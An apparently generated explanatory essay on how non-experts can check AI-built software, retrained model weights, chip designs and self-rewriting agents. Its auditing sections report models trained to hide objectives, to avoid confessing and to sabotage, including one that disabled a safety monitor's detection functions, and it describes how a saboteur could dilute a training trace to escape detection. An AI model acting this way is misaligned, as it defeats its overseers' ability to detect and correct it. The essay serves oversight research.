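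*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) shows the whole project as a map, with up to about eight boxes for the main things the software does and labelled arrows for how they work together. Boxes blink while an agent is working on them, and those it has changed stay highlighted afterwards. Clicking a box or an arrow brings up an explanation in plain language.

Sixteen programmers used a coding agent for three tasks, half of them with the map and half with only a chat window. All 48 pieces of work passed their tests, but both groups did poorly on questions about the features they had just asked the agent to build. Each group earned 44 of 128 points, and the median score was 6.0 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without. Map users earned more of their points for knowing how parts of the program relate and fewer for knowing where things are in the code. They also did better on questions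 about a feature they had not modified, with a median of 2.5 out of 5 compared with 0.5 for the chat-only group. With eight people in each group, both differences could be due to chance.

The agent's changes led to 19 map updates that named the affected parts. Participants looked at an affected part before making their next request in only nine of these cases. All eight map users admitted they had accepted at least some changes without really checking them. They also trusted the agent slightly less than the chat users did, which could be healthy caution or just unfamiliarity with the map. Chou and colleagues did not plant any faults, so the study can't show whether the map helps people catch more faults or makes them raise more false alarms. None of the participants was a lay person.

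With the new limiter, such a map would presumably highlight a box called something like "Spending limit". This would help the owner find where to look in a large system. But the boxes and arrows could stay the same, because the program still checks purchases against a limit. An AI also writes the map's explanations, so the owner would rely on that AI to mention the missing cost.

### What short experiments leave out

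In the study by Balepur and colleagues, the agent users' main program file averaged about 125 lines, while Claude's translation of Bun started from more than half a million lines. A reviewer can reasonably hope to read all of a short program, but much of the work of reviewing a system the size of Bun is deciding what to read, and a fault may depend on two parts that are never read by the same person.

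Lost understanding may also add up over time. In the experiment by Chou and colleagues, each task built on the one before. The median chat user took 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while map users stayed at about the same speed. A map may therefore help more as a project grows, but the tasks lasted 45 minutes altogether and real projects last for years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a general gap in the evidence. Controlled studies can measure whether people gain a skill, but only on a small scale, and records of AI use, which cover far more people, don't show what anyone has learned.

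Reviewers in experiments also encounter faults far more often than most overseers do. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), people looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reviewing code isn't the same as searching a picture, but someone who has approved hundreds of harmless changes may well read the next one less carefully. An experiment in which every participant expects to find a bug will not detect this effect.

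None of these experiments asked people who can't program to approve or reject changes to a large AI-written system. The healthcare operator Ferris and Bonilla describe did oversee such a system, and she had no formal training, but she is a single case, and nobody planted faults to see how many she would miss.

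## Finding out what changed in a model's weights

The reviewers in those experiments had a program to read, but a diff of a retrained model's weights can't be read the same way because none of the numbers has a documented meaning.

The size of the change in a model's weights doesn't show how much its behavior changed. Take a tiny network that computes 2 × max(0, 3x). Changing the 3 to 6 and the 2 to 1 alters every weight but leaves the output the same for every x. Small changes can also have large effects. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) note in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that it can give a model new behaviors while its weights stay very close to the originals.

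Researchers therefore compare what happens inside the two models as they process text. They call this model diffing, after diffs of source code. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) hope that auditors could use it to study only what has changed since the last model they approved.

### Running both models on the same text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. For each token, every layer outputs a list of numbers called activations. A fine-tuned model normally has the same layers as the original, so researchers can give both models the same text and subtract one model's activations from the other's.

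*Narrow Finetuning* did this with 10,000 samples of general text, using a layer halfway through each model and averaging the differences at each of the first five tokens. Because the text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, the average showed what the fine-tuned model had added regardless of subject. To make the average readable, the researchers inserted it into a model that was completing a pattern of repeated words and noted which words came out. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model was writing, a technique called steering. For a model that had learned invented facts about baking, the first method produced words such as "culinary". When asked for a joke about a barista, the steered model wrote about baking cakes.

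An average reveals only what is constant, though. To separate many changes from one another, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, a small network that learns to describe both models' activations with a shared dictionary of features. A feature is a recurring pattern that often corresponds to a concept. Suppose activations were just two numbers, and that at some word the old model has (3, 0) and the new one (3, 2). A crosscoder might describe them like this:

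| Feature | Strength at this word | Pattern in the old model | Pattern in the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

Multiplying each pattern by its strength and adding the results gives back (3, 0) and (3, 2). Feature A is common to both models. Feature B contributes nothing to the old one, so it appears to be new. During training, the crosscoder adjusts the patterns and strengths to reproduce both models' activations closely while using few features at a time. Researchers then sort the features with

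Δ = ½ × (1 + (n − o) / max(n, o)),

where o and n are the lengths of a feature's patterns in the old and new models. Δ is 0.5 for A and 1 for B, and would be 0 for a feature found only in the old model.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and the model Anthropic had fine-tuned it from. Between four and five thousand features were exclusive to each model. These features make a far shorter list than the changed weights would, but most were not immediately interpretable. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive features tend to respond to a lot of text and mix several meanings.

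A list of the features exclusive to one model can also miss important changes. For a few thousand of the shared features, the patterns in the two models had little in common or pointed in opposite directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in a new way. They present all these results as preliminary.

### Features that only look new

Some features that a crosscoder labels as new were already in the old model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced this to the way crosscoders learn to use few features. Training for the original version penalizes the size of each feature's contribution to each model.

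Suppose the old model in the example did contain B faintly, so that its activations were (3, 0.4). If B contributes x to the second number, and the penalty is 1 per unit, the total cost is

(0.4 − x)² + x.

Describing the old model correctly, with x = 0.4, gives a loss of 0.4. Leaving B out gives a loss of only 0.16, the minimum, so the crosscoder sets B's pattern in the old model to zero, and B looks entirely new. Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage. In a second fault, Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder uses one feature for a concept in the new model and different features for the same concept in the old one. The penalty can be the same either way, so training doesn't discourage the duplication.

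They propose two corrections. Latent Scaling uses the activations to calculate how much of a supposedly new feature each model contains. In the example, the ratio of the two amounts is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is new, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. BatchTopK, a different kind of crosscoder, keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each batch of text and doesn't penalize their size. Without that penalty, training doesn't push faint features to zero. The fixed number also discourages duplicates, because they use up places that other features could fill.

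Minder and colleagues used both kinds of crosscoder to compare Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, before and after its training as a chat assistant. The original kind classified 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat version, but most of them failed the Latent Scaling test. Most of the features that the BatchTopK crosscoder classified as exclusive to the chat version passed.

They also tested whether the features matter by adding them to the older model's activations and running the result through the rest of the chat model. Near the start of a response, the half of BatchTopK's top 3,176 features ranked most exclusive closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, and the other half closed 6%. Over whole responses, even the complete dictionary closed only 59%, so an overseer could read every entry and still miss much of what changed. The method also can't distinguish a new feature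 from an old one that now responds to different text.

One alternative is to train a dictionary of features on the old model, continue training it on the new one and track how the features move, as Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues do in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this method changes the text and the model in separate stages, which helps show whether fine-tuning caused a difference. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends crosscoders to models with different designs, which matters because new releases often differ in design from earlier models.

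*Diff Mining* (2026) compares only the scores that the two models give to each possible next token. In its simplest form, it lists the tokens whose scores most often change the most. These tokens can hint at the purpose of the fine-tuning even when the text is about something else. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that using a language model to describe behavioural differences in plain words worked about as well as a method based on features. Looking inside the models may therefore not be necessary, and an overseer with no access to the weights could start with such descriptions.

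### Blind audits of altered models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a change deliberately planted in a model. They trained the model to exploit flaws in the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated it without knowing what the change was. Three teams had access to the weights and the training data, and all three identified the hidden objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, using unusual prompts to get past the concealment, and examining features with sparse autoencoders, which are dictionaries like a crosscoder's but for a single model. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill, but a non-expert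 overseer can demand access on the auditors' behalf.

Human teams can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, so in July 2025 Anthropic gave the same model to an AI agent, as described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and often stuck with an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Feature-based tools and a search of the training data were key to success. Anthropic had used this model while developing the agent, so the figures may be too high. Another Anthropic agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged.

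A test on one hidden objective is a narrow basis for choosing tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of the Llama 3.3 70B model, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with documents describing it or with example conversations, and then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other. This made 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each one 16 times with each set of tools.

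| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many texts, written by a second AI, for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the model must accept | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automatic tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

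Without a second AI to write varied inputs, the three most successful techniques did no better than chat alone. The agent often failed to use them, or used them badly. Steering models towards honesty was harmful because they often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

Tools that look inside the model raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. They made the results slightly worse when the model had received the stronger training against confessing. How the model was trained mattered about as much as which tool the agent used. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group and 22.2% of those on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training.

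The agent had ten guesses per attempt, and one correct guess counted as success. An overseer would have to work out which of the ten to believe. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in an unaltered model. None of these tools compared the altered model with the original, which an overseer of a self-changing system will often have.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur's fix was to make the monitor's detection functions return empty lists. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and a human researcher had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly.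 He was more than 97% confident that each saboteur was one, and gave each harmless model less than a 50% chance of being one.

The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but these were hard to spot among thousands that showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. An overseer who receives only the summary of an automated audit should therefore also ask for the worst individual cases. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to evade audits, and the researcher was an expert who does this work for Anthropic's real releases.

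### Whether planted changes are too easy to find

Experimenters who plant a habit usually train the model on thousands of examples of the same thing. Real retraining covers many subjects at once, so its effects may be much harder to find. *Narrow Finetuning* provides the best evidence for this objection. In its tests, a GPT-5 agent received the words and steered texts derived from the activation differences of 33 altered models. With up to five further prompts, the agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent with 50 prompts but without this material did so in 39%.

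When the researchers applied the method to broad training as a chat assistant, they found little or no trace. They think narrow fine-tuning leaves such clear traces because every example shares a subject, so the model learns to keep that subject active all the time. Mixing in one ordinary text for every ten planted ones weakened the traces considerably, which supports this explanation. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the score for naming only the general topic. So a tool that succeeds nine times in ten on planted changes could be almost useless on a routine update.

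One reply is that some of the changes overseers fear are narrow. An AI or an employee who secretly trains one habit into a model would leave this kind of trace. The traces were still detectable when the comparison also included all of the model's ordinary chat training. But a careful saboteur could mix ordinary text into the training data to hide the trace. Doing this also weakened the planted beliefs in one small model, but it weakened them much less in two others, so the saboteur would often lose little by it.

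Experimenters can also make the changes they plant more realistic. Sheshadri and colleagues varied the training to do this, and Treutlein and colleagues trained their saboteurs on records of real work at Anthropic. Both teams still planted the behaviour deliberately, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour which emerges more diffusely may be harder to find.

The methods have found some things that nobody planted. Anthropic reports that its agent found a "spiritual bliss" state in Claude 4, a behaviour described in that model's published safety assessment. This is encouraging, but nobody can tell what the agent missed without a list of everything there was to find. The success rates on planted changes are probably best taken as optimistic estimates of how often the methods would find subtle changes that arise in normal training.

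### What a feature label is worth

Most feature-based tools end up giving a non-expert a few words about each feature. Minder and colleagues describe a feature from the Gemma chat model as responding to questions about personal experiences and emotions. Its strength was 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" The two questions are easier to judge than the label because anyone can see how they differ.

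Usually an AI writes the label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes the standard procedure, in which one language model reads texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. A second model then uses the description to predict whether the feature will respond to new texts. *C²R* (2026) gave the first model 15 samples per feature and tested the second on 15 others. The second model's judgements matched those of people 97.3% of the time, which makes it a good substitute for a human judge but does not mean that 97.3% of the labels were correct.

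A label can pass this test and still be too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to purchases that exceed a limit, and its label is "purchases". If the test includes only texts about such purchases, football and the weather, the label predicts every response correctly. It would wrongly predict a response to a purchase within the limit, but the test may not include one.

The same label can also fit several features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines this problem in 722 features labelled by people. It predicts that the problem is worse for labels written by AI, but did not measure those. Minder and colleagues found several features connected with refusing requests. One responds to requests for harmful instructions. Another responds strongly to a hostile remark about French people, but not at all to "How to build a bomb?" An overseer who sees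 both labelled "refusal" could easily think they do the same thing.

No one seems to have established how often labels mislead. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in label scores to choices in the testing procedure, so scores from different tools may not be comparable. According to *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), these scores measure the quality of the explanation, not whether the feature reflects anything the model computes. The usual methods also fail to control the share of false discoveries. If researchers tested 4,000 meaningless features for a link with some behaviour, and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 200 would pass. In the original kind of crosscoder, artefacts that looked like new features also had the labels that predicted the features' responses worst.

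Even an accurate label may not lead to the right conclusion. In the models that faked solutions to programming problems, the tool correctly reported features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the faking. Similar labels were more useful in another group of models, which had learned to criticise laws on AI. Labels about regulation prompted the agent to ask about specific policies until the bias appeared, which raised its success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16.

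The owner of the spending agent might learn that a retrained model has a new feature labelled "prices and discounts". The feature could be harmless, or it could be why the model now sends the limiter a cost of zero. The label gives the owner a reason to run the old and new models on the same purchases and compare the costs they output.

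## Inspecting hardware that people did not design

If a retrained model reports the wrong costs to the spending limiter, the agent's owner can go back to the old model the same afternoon. A mistake in a chip is much harder to undo. Designers have to correct the design, pay the factory for another production run and wait months, and the chips already in use keep the fault. In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions wrong because a table built into the chip lacked a few entries. Intel offered free replacements and took a charge of $475 million. Software can sometimes avoid the faulty part of a chip but can't repair it, so engineers do most of their checking before manufacture.

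### From description to chip

Engineers usually write a digital circuit in a hardware description language such as Verilog. Language models can write it too. In 2023, according to NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, GPT-4 wrote the Verilog for a chip that then went to a factory. A hardware version of the spending limiter might contain this line:

```
assign refuse = (spent + cost) > limit;
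```

Hardware description code looks like software, but it describes components that all work at once. For a circuit that updates a total and checks it against a limit, a synthesis tool turns the code into a netlist, a list of components and their connections. The netlist includes an adder to calculate the new total and a comparator to check it against the limit. Another tool arranges the components and the wires between them to produce the layout, from which the factory builds the chip layer by layer. Engineers can check the result of each step against the one before.

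| Step | What engineers compare | How |
|---|---|---|
| Specification to description | What the circuit should do and what the description does | Simulation, tests and proofs |
| Description to netlist | The logic of the two | Equivalence checking |
| Netlist to layout | The listed connections and the ones the layout really makes | Software that works back from the layout to a netlist |
| Layout to chip | The intended circuit and the physical one | Electrical tests on every chip, and images of a few |

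An overseer who can't read Verilog can still ask for the results of all four. Only the first comparison requires someone to know what the circuit is for.

The second comparison is especially useful when an AI is asked to make circuits smaller. The condition `spent > limit` needs no adder, so the faulty limiter uses less chip space and power than the correct one. An AI scored on saving space could easily arrive at it. Equivalence checking would reject the change and show a purchase for which the two circuits give different outputs.

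### Thompson's evolved circuit

All of this assumes that a circuit does what its description implies, but *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) reports one that did not. The circuit ran on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with a grid of small cells that a computer can reconfigure and reconnect by writing to the chip's memory. It had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

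Telling the two tones apart would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson limited the circuit to 100 cells, with no clock and no components outside the chip. Many people thought the task was impossible. A signal takes less than 5 nanoseconds to pass through a cell, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds.

Nobody designed the circuit. A string of 1,800 bits determined what the cells did and how they were connected, and a program searched for a good string:

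1. It started with 50 random strings.
2. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit on how far its average output voltage differed between the tones.
3. It kept the best string and produced 49 others by combining good ones and flipping a few bits at random, 2.7 on average.
4. It went back to step 2 with the new strings.

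At first, the best circuit put out 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output, and after about 4,100, the best one made no visible mistakes. The run took two to three weeks.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced the connections and found that about half of the circuit had no path to the output. Next, he used a program to hold cells at constant values, a few more at a time, for as long as the circuit kept working. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed, including some with no path to the output. When Thompson held one of these constant, the circuit worked much worse, even though no other cell used the value it computed.

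The circuit also depended on the temperature and on the particular piece of silicon. The chip had stayed within 5 degrees of about 31°C during the search, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. At 43°C and at 23.5°C, its output was no longer steady for one of the tones. When Thompson loaded the final 50 strings into a different part of the same chip, the score of the best one fell by about 7%. Another of the 50 was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit did worse on a second chip of the same model.

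An overseer could therefore have had a complete and accurate 1,800-bit description of this circuit without being able to tell whether it would work on the next chip, and a diff of the two copies would have shown no differences.

Thompson and Paul Layzell later tried to work out how the circuit measured time. They redrew it as a logic diagram and found that all its feedback loops settle within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high. The input then stays high for 500 microseconds with the slower tone or 50 microseconds with the faster one, and measurements of power consumption and internal signals found no activity in the circuit during that time. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, the output correctly reflects how long the pulse lasted. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips could tell the tones apart. Thompson and Layzell's best guess was that a small,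 unintended store of electric charge slowly fills or empties while the input is high.

The two analysts could explain most of the rest. Whatever changes during the pulse affects how one part of the circuit oscillates afterwards, and the other parts turn this into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie next to signals whose timing is critical, and probably alter their delays slightly. It matters more to a user whether the circuit might run well for months and then suddenly misbehave. The analysts considered this very unlikely, because each high pulse resets the whole circuit.

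Thompson planned to make such circuits more dependable by scoring each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, kept at different temperatures and voltages. He admitted that this might not work, since no set of tests can include every combination of conditions.

### Radio circuits that look random

Radio chips contain passive structures, which are pieces of metal that filter, split or match signals without transistors. Engineers traditionally choose them from a small set of familiar shapes. Kaushik Sengupta's research group at Princeton starts from what the circuit has to do and has AI work backwards to a design (Princeton University, 2025). In the group's best-known paper, *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (2024), Karahan, Liu and colleagues say that their deep-learning method produces designs in minutes.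 Many of these structures are grids of tiles, each either metal or empty, and look rather like QR codes. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*.

Engineers accept such a structure because it gives the right response in a simulation of its electromagnetic field and in later measurements on a finished chip. Thompson also relied on measurement, but the evidence for the metal structures is much better. Their simulations use well-understood physics, whereas no simulation reproduced his circuit. The structures are also linear, so doubling the input doubles the output, and signals at different frequencies don't interfere with one another. Engineers can therefore measure the response at closely spaced frequencies across a band and predict how the structure will respond to any signal in that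 band. Transistors aren't linear, so a few measurements of Thompson's circuit or of a processor reveal much less about how it will handle other inputs.

The lack of understanding becomes a problem when a design fails, because nobody knows which tiles to change. In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) tested whether a language model could help. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 each layout as a grid of text characters and did not let it use a calculator or other tools. The model had to describe the layout as an equivalent circuit of familiar components, such as inductors and capacitors, and predict how it would respond.

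The model correctly identified the connections in all 22 layouts, except for one isolated tile that it missed. It was much worse at identifying a design's purpose. Eight layouts were meant for a particular frequency, and the model's estimate was within 15% of that frequency for only three. Its predicted responses had roughly the right shape, but their features were about 16% too low in frequency.

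An equivalent circuit is useful to an overseer because an engineer can test it, which is much harder to do with a short label on a feature in a neural network. Zhou and Sengupta simulated the circuits exactly as the model had generated them and found that most of the error came from the circuits rather than from the model's arithmetic.

The model also tried to repair seven designs that had missed their specifications. It could change at most 12 of a design's 324 tiles and ask for up to five simulations. It improved all seven and brought five within specification. In one design, it changed two tiles, which disconnected a piece of metal from the ground and joined it to the signal path. It predicted that the loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.42 decibels, and the simulation gave 0.46. Across all its edits, it correctly predicted whether the loss would rise or fall 21 times out of 26. But Zhou and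 Sengupta did not try random or automatic edits with the same number of simulations, so a simple search might have repaired as many designs.

### AlphaEvolve's changes to Google's chips

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also searches by trial and error, but it edits code that people can read. A language model proposes changes to a program and an automatic evaluator scores the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve keeps only the best-scoring correct programs for the model to change further.

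Google's 2025 white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, describes how the AI system of the same name edited the design of a Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), one of the company's AI processors. The system had to reduce the area and power consumption of an arithmetic circuit without changing its function. Engineers had already heavily optimised the circuit's Verilog code, but AlphaEvolve found and removed some bits that the circuit didn't need.

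The hardware limiter shows why such an edit needs checking. If totals and costs can each be at most 100, their sum is at most 200, which fits into eight binary digits (0 to 255). A ninth digit would always be zero, so removing it is harmless. An edit that removed one more digit would look almost the same in a diff, but the remaining seven digits can hold only 0 to 127. With a total of 95 and a cost of 40, the sum would come out as 7 instead of 135, and the limiter would allow the purchase.

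Google required AlphaEvolve's proposal to pass what the white paper calls robust verification methods, and TPU designers confirmed that it was correct. The ordinary synthesis tools that Google uses later in the process independently found the same saving. This makes the edit less impressive as a discovery, but it should reassure an overseer.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 engineers regularly used AlphaEvolve in designing TPUs. In that announcement Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, says that it proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next TPUs. The announcement doesn't describe the circuit or any checks, and Dean may mean the edit from 2025. If Google ran an equivalence check, the circuit's counterintuitive form is no reason for alarm, because the circuit would provably compute the same results as the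 one it replaced. Thompson's circuit was strange too, but the only evidence for it was that it had worked when he measured it. When an AI produces a baffling design, an overseer should ask whether the evidence for it is a proof or only measurements.

Google used a different safeguard for some of AlphaEvolve's changes to software by limiting what AlphaEvolve could edit. In one project, AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula to choose which machine in a data centre gets the next job. The formula only ranks machines that Google's scheduler has already found able to run the job, so a bad formula would waste capacity but couldn't send a job to an unsuitable machine. The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Google preferred AlphaEvolve to a reinforcement-learning system partly because engineers can read and debug the formula. In another project, AlphaEvolve worked on a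 kernel used to train the Gemini models, and could change only how the program divides a large multiplication into smaller ones. Its changes made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

AlphaEvolve had more freedom when it edited the low-level code that a compiler had produced for another kernel. Google therefore compared every proposed version with the original on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. If an AI edits its own code, an overseer with no expertise in kernels could copy the first approach by asking engineers to restrict the AI to choices that can affect speed but not results.

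### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

Google has also used AI to lay out chips. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a system trained by reinforcement learning could place a chip's large blocks at least as well as human engineers, in under six hours. Google later used the method for several generations of TPUs.

Other specialists were not convinced. In 2023 a group at the University of California San Diego that included Andrew Kahng tried to reproduce the results and found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, generally did better. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at the software company Synopsys, argued that the paper had left out important details and made unfair comparisons. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in 2024 that the San Diego group had not first trained the system on other chips,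 as they had for the original paper, and had used much less computing power. *Nature* looked into the criticisms and let the paper stand, with an addendum.

An outsider would struggle to judge who is right, since Google's chip designs are confidential and the public examples use older technology. But an overseer who has to approve a particular chip doesn't need to know. The dispute is over whether the method finds better layouts than other methods do. Software can check whether a layout matches its netlist and whether signals will arrive on time, whichever method produced it. If the critics are right, Google's chips may be slightly slower or larger than they could have been, but they will still compute the right answers.

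### Comparing a finished chip with its layout

None of these checks can show that the factory built the layout it received. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) notes that finding a malicious alteration in hardware takes highly specialised equipment and expertise. It argues that imaging the chip is the most direct and thorough way to look for one.

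To make the images, a laboratory strips away the upper layers of the chip and photographs the lowest ones with an electron microscope. Most of a digital chip consists of rows of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each carry out a simple logical operation, so software can compare the images with the layout cell by cell. The system in *EVHA* (2022), for example, counts the cells in each row and gives a warning if the number is wrong. Within each cell, it pairs every shape in the image with its counterpart in the layout and measures how closely they match.

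Endres Puschner, Steffen Becker and colleagues tested this kind of inspection in 2023, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. They used chips from four generations of manufacturing technology (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres). Nobody could alter the finished chips, so the colleague who had designed them made small changes to the layouts instead. The inspectors then looked for differences between the chips and the layouts without knowing what the colleague had changed or where.

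They found 37 of the 40 changes, missing three on the 28-nanometre chip and none on the three older generations. Their software also flagged 500 unaltered cells among more than 1.5 million, or about one in 3,000, so 93% of its 537 alarms were false. A person who spent five minutes on each flagged cell would need about 45 hours to check them all. At the same false-alarm rate, the software would wrongly flag about 33,000 cells on a processor with 100 million.

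Preparing for the inspection also takes a lot of work. The team prepared the chips with complex chemical and mechanical methods, took several thousand images and aligned them precisely with the layouts. On the smallest chip, a speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells. Becker expects better results from a clean room and from microscopes built for imaging chips. But current AI processors have much finer features than the chip on which the team missed changes, so inspecting them is probably harder.

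Imaging destroys the chip, so an overseer can never use a chip they have inspected and has to assume that the others are the same. Inspecting one chip is enough if the factory altered all of them. If it altered only 5%, the overseer would have to destroy 45 chips for a 90% chance of including an altered one, by the same calculation as for sampling software changes.

The overseer also needs a trustworthy layout, which has to come from the designers rather than the factory. Even then, a perfect match shows only that the factory followed the layout. If an AI had put an unwanted function into the hardware description, the layout would contain it too, and the chip would still match. A mismatch could come from dirt, a manufacturing defect, an unrecorded late correction or sabotage, and finding out which requires someone who can work out what the cell does.

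Imaging would not reveal Thompson's circuit, because it exists only as bits in the memory of an ordinary FPGA, and the metal and silicon look the same whatever that memory contains.

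## What the records of self-rewriting AI systems show

Thompson tried to explain his evolved circuit by studying it in its finished form, and part of it is still not understood. An AI agent that rewrites its own source code can leave a much fuller record, including the text of every change, the version it started from and test results.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea for an AI that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice and rely on test scores instead. Google's AlphaEvolve also selects programs by score, but the Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own scaffold. It starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and can view or overwrite whole files. Each round then has five steps:

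1. A program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, worded like a request to a programmer.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code.
4. The program tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, then on 50 more if it does well enough. The most promising agents get 200.
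5. The new agent joins the archive, with a link to its parent, if it runs and can still edit code.

The chance of picking a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children).

An agent that scores 50% and has nine working children gets a selection weight of 0.050. One that scores 20% and has none gets 0.047, so the program is almost as likely to pick the weaker agent. This is deliberate, because a poor version can lead to a good one. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

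After 80 rounds, the system's score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Only about half of the new agents could still edit code. The system could not change the underlying model's weights, the tasks, the scoring, the archive or the rule for picking parents. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now, but the records are still useful.

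### Six changes behind the best agent

Zhang and colleagues traced the best SWE-bench agent back to the original and published the diffs along the way. They contain six changes:

1. Reject a solution that is empty or edits only test files, and try again.
2. View selected lines of a file instead of the whole file.
3. Replace one exact passage instead of overwriting the file.
4. Summarise the earlier conversation when it gets too long.
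5. Write up to three solutions, test each and choose the best.
6. Look at earlier solutions and their test results before writing another.

A lay overseer could follow this list and check it for gaps. Each diff gives two short codes, calculated from the file's contents before and after the change. For the editing tool, the second change goes from 59137ee to 16ae521 and the third from 16ae521 to 757f5c2. The codes match, so nobody edited the file in between without recording it. Someone who can rewrite the whole record could also replace the codes, so the overseer needs a copy that the agent can't alter.

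A record of ancestry also lets overseers trace a fault to the change that introduced it without reading code. Suppose an agent overspends after six changes, but the original version did not. Overseers can take a version about halfway between the two and test whether it makes a purchase of 10 when it has already spent 95. If it does, the fault arose at or before that version, and otherwise it arose later. Repeating the test on the remaining half finds the faulty change in at most three tests for six changes, or ten for 1,000, provided the fault persists once it appears.

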